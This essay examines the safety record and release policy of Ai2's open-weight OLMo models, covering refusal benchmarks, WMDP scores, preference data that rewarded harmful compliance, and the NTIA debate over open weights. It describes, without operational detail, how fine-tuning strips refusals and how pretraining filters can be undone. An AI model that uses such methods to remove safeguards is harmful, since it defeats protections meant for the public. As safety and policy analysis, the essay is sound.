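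The Instruct model was safest right after supervised finetuning, when its rates were 3.0% and 4.8%. Preference finetuning made both versions less safe, which fits Goodfire's finding that some of the "preferred" answers in Olmo 3's data complied with harmful requests. Ai2's method for building the Think preference data could easily produce such examples. For each prompt, the team took the preferred answer from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a very small Qwen model. If the large model complied with a harmful request and the small one refused, the pair would train Olmo to comply.

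Safety testing has not kept up with every later release. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a model with a different architecture, post-trained on data designed for Olmo 3. The researchers say they have not considered what the new architecture means for safety.

### Tests of dangerous knowledge

Nearly all of these scores measure whether a model refuses the requests it should and answers the rest. They don't measure how much harm it could do if it complied. A weak model that agrees to help with a cyberattack may be less dangerous than a strong one that usually refuses.

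Of the four tests added for Olmo 3, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) comes closest to measuring dangerous capability. It asks multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that bear on weapons or attacks. Ettinger and colleagues used 734 of them and left the test out of the headline average. They report the error rate, so a higher number means a safer model. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct had an error rate of 33.5%, so it answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly. Guessing would get a quarter right. OLMo 2 32B answered 57% correctly, so by this measure the newer model is more dangerous, even though it scores higher for refusals.

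The comparable Qwen 3 model, which people could already download, answered 71% correctly. WMDP is also only a rough measure. Answering an exam question requires far less than building a weapon, and the test counts an answer in the wrong format as an error, which makes the model look safer. The other three new tests cover disguised harmful requests, insulting text about social groups, and stereotypes. None of the paper's ten safety tests examines whether the model could help someone through a dangerous project from start to finish.

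### When someone retrains the weights

The main objection to relying on safety training in an open model is that refusals come from post-training, and anyone who has the weights can do more post-training to remove them. In the Tülu 3 experiment, leaving out 12% of one dataset lowered the model's score by 18 points, which shows how much the choice of examples matters.

Finetuning can weaken a model's safety training unintentionally. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that openly released models became more likely to give harmful answers after further finetuning. The researchers also finetuned GPT-4o mini, a closed model, on two general-purpose instruction datasets through OpenAI's service. Its harmful answers became less common, and the service's log showed a safety check, so the researchers inferred that OpenAI had built safeguards into the process.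 Ai2 has no equivalent, because it doesn't see what people do with a downloaded model. A filter such as WildGuard doesn't solve the problem, since whoever runs the model can leave it switched off.

Supporters of open data can reply, in part, that removing a model's refusals won't bring out dangerous knowledge it never learned. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, which makes the pretraining corpus a natural place to intervene. Such work requires more than a model's weights, and the paper credits several projects, including Dolma, with advancing it by publishing how they selected their data.

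*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested the idea on language models by filtering dangerous material out of the text before pretraining. A later study of the same approach in biology models, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), reports that undoing the effect of that filtering took up to 10,000 finetuning steps, or 305 million tokens. The study calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, and says that undoing it takes orders of magnitude more computation than undoing safeguards added in post-training. Still, 305 million tokens is less than 0.01% of OLMo 2's pretraining mix. A well-equipped group with the right text could do that much finetuning, so filtering makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out.

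Other researchers are trying to make removed knowledge even harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of a pretraining corpus and also periodically trained the model to become *worse* at predicting such text. Bringing a 1-billion-weight model's predictions up to the level of an unfiltered model then took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did with filtering alone. The experiment used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the model was far smaller than Olmo 3.1 32B. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was meant to learn, although this trade-off improved in larger models.

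*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defenses available but describes other limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Researchers also don't yet know which training text produces which abilities, so a developer can't be sure what to remove. Ai2's public corpora are well suited to studying that question. Matlin and Chakraborty's method for tracing social reasoning through Olmo 3's training data could, in principle, trace hazardous knowledge as well. But unlike a closed company, a fully open developer that filtered its corpus would publish its filtering rules and so tell people what to look for.

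## Why did the team judge open release worth the risk, and how did that fit the policy debate?

Ai2 could train its models to refuse harmful requests, but it couldn't stop people who downloaded the weights from undoing that training. Its researchers released the weights anyway, and gave their reasons in the ethics statement of the first OLMo paper, *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024). Hajishirzi is the last of the paper's 43 authors, and the statement is probably the closest thing to her own account of why the risk was worth taking.

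The team argued that researchers need open models to learn what language models can and can't do, and that openness lets more people take part in developing them. Others could also build on OLMo instead of training a model from scratch, which would save money and energy. The team conceded that people might use the models in unintended and harmful ways, but argued that openness would also speed up work on understanding and preventing those harms, because more people could try more approaches. It added that developers had released a number of comparable models under very permissive licences in the previous year, so a stricter licence for OLMo "would not remove the overall risk in the field".

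Goodfire's work on Olmo 3's preference data is the kind of research predicted in the first reply. But the reply doesn't show that openness helps prevention more than it helps misuse, and the authors don't try to estimate either effect.

### When comparable models already exist

The second reply is easier to check. On eight tests of common sense and basic knowledge, the 7-billion-weight OLMo averaged 69.3. Meta's Llama 2 of the same size averaged 70.5, and two other downloadable models, Falcon and MPT, averaged 70.3 and 69.8. Someone looking for a model to misuse would have gained no ability by choosing OLMo over the others. None of the eight tests measured dangerous skills, but OLMo's ordinary scores make it unlikely that it was unusually good at them.

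Groeneveld and colleagues reported only one safety test, ToxiGen, which measures how often a model writes toxic text. The base model did so 81.4% of the time, and the post-trained assistant 1.7%. Ai2 released both, so a user who wanted a model without safety training could use the base model.

The wording of the reply is weaker than it first sounds, because hardly any single decision could *remove* the risk in a whole field. The relevant measure is how much risk OLMo added, which in early 2024 was probably very little.

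That reasoning works only for a model that adds little to what people can already download. A developer who trained the first open-weight model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen couldn't use this argument, because no comparable model would exist. The argument can also fail when developers use it repeatedly. Each release becomes one of the comparable models that the next developer cites, and a long series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could add up to a large increase in the capabilities anyone can download.

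The comparison also covers only part of what Ai2 released, because most of the comparable models came without their full training data and code. The ethics statement doesn't address whether publishing the data and code creates additional risks. This was probably a minor concern for OLMo. One of the two clusters the team trained it on had 216 high-end graphics processors, and a group with that much hardware had other ways to get a model. Finetuning the finished weights takes far less hardware.

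### Farhadi's Senate statement and the licence OLMo didn't get

In his statement to the Senate forum, Farhadi disputed the belief that closed models are inherently safer, writing that "Closed and safe are not synonyms". He argued that research into trust, safety and explainability depends on transparency, and that researchers without access to the whole of a model are "operating in the dark".

He asked the senators for public investment in computing power, data and, most importantly, evaluation. He also asked for incentives for open and safe development, including "reasonable protections for model developers", and for better public education about AI. He thought it was too early to regulate explainability, since nobody yet knew why AI systems make the decisions they do.

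Farhadi was right that keeping a model secret doesn't make it safe, but releasing it doesn't either. Much of the case for closed models is about control, since a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off the user. Farhadi's argument was about scrutiny and didn't address that advantage. He came closest to discussing misuse in a sentence about licensing.

He told the senators that Ai2 released its models and datasets "when possible" under its own ImpACT licence, which restricted some uses and set people's rights and responsibilities according to a risk assessment. When OLMo came out only months later, in February 2024, Ai2 released its code and weights under Apache 2.0 instead. This standard software licence lets people use, change and sell the work for any purpose if they keep the legal notices.

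The change probably reduced safety only slightly. Licence terms won't deter a criminal who wants help writing malware, so ImpACT's restrictions would mainly have bound the companies and universities that obey such terms. But the restrictions would have given Ai2 legal grounds to act against a known offender. The OLMo paper defended the permissive licence by pointing to what other developers had done, and didn't discuss whether a stricter one would have worked.

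### The government asks about open weights

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for a public consultation on openly released weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, opened the consultation in February 2024. It asked about the risks and benefits of making the weights of "dual-use foundation models" widely available, and what the government should do about them. NTIA received 332 written comments (NTIA, 2024).

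The executive order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that has at least tens of billions of weights and is very good, or could easily be modified to become very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The first OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, were too small to meet this definition.

In a comment that Stanford HAI (2024) published, researchers from Stanford and Princeton asked the agency to consider the "marginal risk" of open models, meaning how much they increase risk compared with closed models or older technologies such as search engines. Instructions for making a poison are dangerous, but a model that gives them adds little risk if anyone can find them with a web search. The researchers also said that access to weights was essential for several kinds of research on security, safety and how models work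 internally.

Most commenters who addressed the idea agreed with it. In its report to the president, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency counted a risk as marginal only if it passed three comparisons:

1. The risk is greater when the weights are widely available than when a similar model stays closed.
2. The risk is greater than that from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the order's definition.
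3. The risk comes from future releases and goes beyond that from weights already in circulation.

The OLMo ethics statement relies on the third comparison, between OLMo and other models people could download. It doesn't consider whether OLMo would be safer on Ai2's own servers, where the institute could have watched how people used it. NTIA also warned against taking the third comparison too far, writing that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another unsafe open model.

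### What the commenters disagreed about

OpenAI gave NTIA an example of what a developer loses by releasing weights. It had worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 models. If the weights had been public, OpenAI said, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without any contact with the company.

OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the example is a good one. How much the intervention achieved depends on what the hackers could use instead, so cutting off users becomes less valuable as open models catch up. Stability AI, which releases open models, told NTIA that Meta's Llama 2 had rivaled GPT-3.5 within about eight months. Hackers who lost access to GPT-3.5 could therefore have switched to a similar model, but GPT-4 would have been harder to replace.

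The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for stronger AI safety rules, estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about 1.5 years, based on their scores on standard tests. The company Unlearn.AI thought open models took six months to a year to match OpenAI's, and Meta said nobody could give a general figure. The Stanford and Princeton approach takes existing technology as its baseline, and these estimates suggest how quickly that baseline moves. A dangerous ability that exists only in a closed model today may be in an open one within a year or two.

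The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security raised a problem with relying on size. Evo, an open model for biology, has about 7 billion weights, the same as the larger of the first OLMo models. Less than a month after its release, someone had finetuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that when weights are public, a developer's choice to leave out a dangerous ability is "far from final". It wanted the government to prepare export controls on open models in case they became necessary, but did not ask for the controls to be imposed at that point.

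Many companies and nonprofits defended openness more strongly. The Open Source Initiative, which promotes open source, published a selection of their comments in *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. Databricks, a software company, argued that developers should be free to release even the most advanced models. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that has also published models with their training data, came closest to Hajishirzi's position. It said that restrictions would have major drawbacks and achieve little, and that access to training data helps people find signs that a model is unsafe for a particular use.

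Ai2 is not on that list, and none of the report's 286 endnotes cites a comment from it. No comment by Ai2 has been found, so this section relies on its other statements for its position. NTIA named the institute among the developers that had released weights, and it cited Lambert twice, once for a newsletter article on how quickly the cost of training a model of a given ability falls.

### Why NTIA neither restricted nor endorsed open weights

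According to NTIA's July 2024 report, open release differs from most decisions a developer makes because the developer can no longer see what users do or take the model back. Websites can remove the files, but people who already have them can pass them on. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. NTIA noted that licences restricting use can be hard to enforce, and that researchers had stripped the safety training from a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model for less than $200. The same loss of control has benefits, since a hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to an outside company.

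The agency concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that restrictions were warranted, or that they never would be. It recommended that the government leave open weights unrestricted for now and monitor the risks. It also argued that a ban would hold back the research needed to find out how dangerous the models were.

As NTIA itself pointed out, most research on open models uses models that developers have already released, so researchers may find proof that a model is too dangerous to release only after its release, when nobody can recall it. Waiting for evidence is reasonable if mistakes are easy to correct, but releasing a dangerous model could be a permanent mistake.

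NTIA proposed using the best closed models as an early warning. The government would measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a new ability appearing in a leading closed model and in an open one. Officials would test the closed models during that time and decide whether to act. NTIA said that if, for example, a person with a specialized master's degree could use a language model to make a weapon from materials that a specialty supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. But NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them.

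NTIA was also uneasy about the size threshold it had inherited from the executive order. Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3 fell below the threshold but beat the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several tests.

### Ai2's advice to the Trump administration

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the White House then asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. Ai2 (2025) recommended that the government fund a "truly open ecosystem" of institutions that share models, data and code, and avoid "burdensome requirements" on open-source AI. Ai2 warned that if the United States regulated too much, breakthroughs would happen overseas, without American values or oversight.

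The tone had changed since Farhadi's statement to the Senate, in which he called thoughtful regulation "essential" for creating the right incentives and asked for development that was both open and safe. The 2025 summary doesn't discuss misuse or explain which requirements would count as burdensome. A rule that developers test whether a model could help with biological weapons before releasing its weights might seem burdensome to a small nonprofit and still be sensible for the most capable models. Ai2 also stood to benefit directly from the funding it recommended, although a nonprofit that publishes its results can reasonably argue that others would benefit too.

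The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. It said that developers should decide for themselves whether to release a model openly, but that the government should support open models. It said these models were valuable to start-ups and researchers, and could increase American influence by becoming standards around the world. It also proposed giving researchers better access to computing power. These positions were close to what Ai2 wanted, but many other groups had asked for similar things, and there is no sign that Ai2's submission was decisive. The plan also called for the government to test the most advanced models for national security risks.

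### What a short runway means for developers

Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, suggested that rising costs and secrecy might make open models fall further behind closed ones, which would leave more time to prepare for the risks of new capabilities before open models have them.

In 2024, commenters told NTIA that open models trailed closed ones by an estimated six months to a year and a half. Even a year and a half gives a government little time to test a closed model, agree on what the results mean and write a rule. With only six months, it would have to do most of that work before the dangerous ability appeared in a closed model.

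A developer can also try to reduce the risk by filtering the training data, but the marginal risk may still be large. Suppose that removing cyberattack material lowers a new model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%, and that the developer's previous open model scored 40%. Filtering has made the release less dangerous, but people who could download a model that scored 40% can now download one that scores 80%. A full judgment would also have to consider what other open models can do and how much the same skills help people defend computer systems.

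The argument in the OLMo ethics statement still holds for small research models. A hacker who can download a stronger open-weight model, such as the Qwen model that beat Olmo 3.1 32B on questions about weapons and attacks, has little reason to choose Olmo, let alone one of the much smaller Olmicro models. But a small model trained for a specialized purpose, as Evo was, can be dangerous without being good at anything else. Small models are also harder to control after release because they run on personal computers. NTIA noted that large models are more likely to need commercial data centers, where a takedown request may have some effect.

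The developer of a leading model can't use the OLMo argument, because no comparable model is available to download. It could point out that closed models already have the same abilities, but the developer of a closed model can still cut off a hacker, as OpenAI did. To justify release, it would need evidence about the model itself, gathered before anyone outside has the weights, including what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals and finetuned it for the worst uses. Groeneveld and colleagues reported no such tests for OLMo, and there was little need for them with a model that trailed Llama 2. But they presented OLMo as narrowing the gap between fully open models and leading ones, and the more they narrowed it, the less they could have relied on the existence of comparable models to justify the next release.
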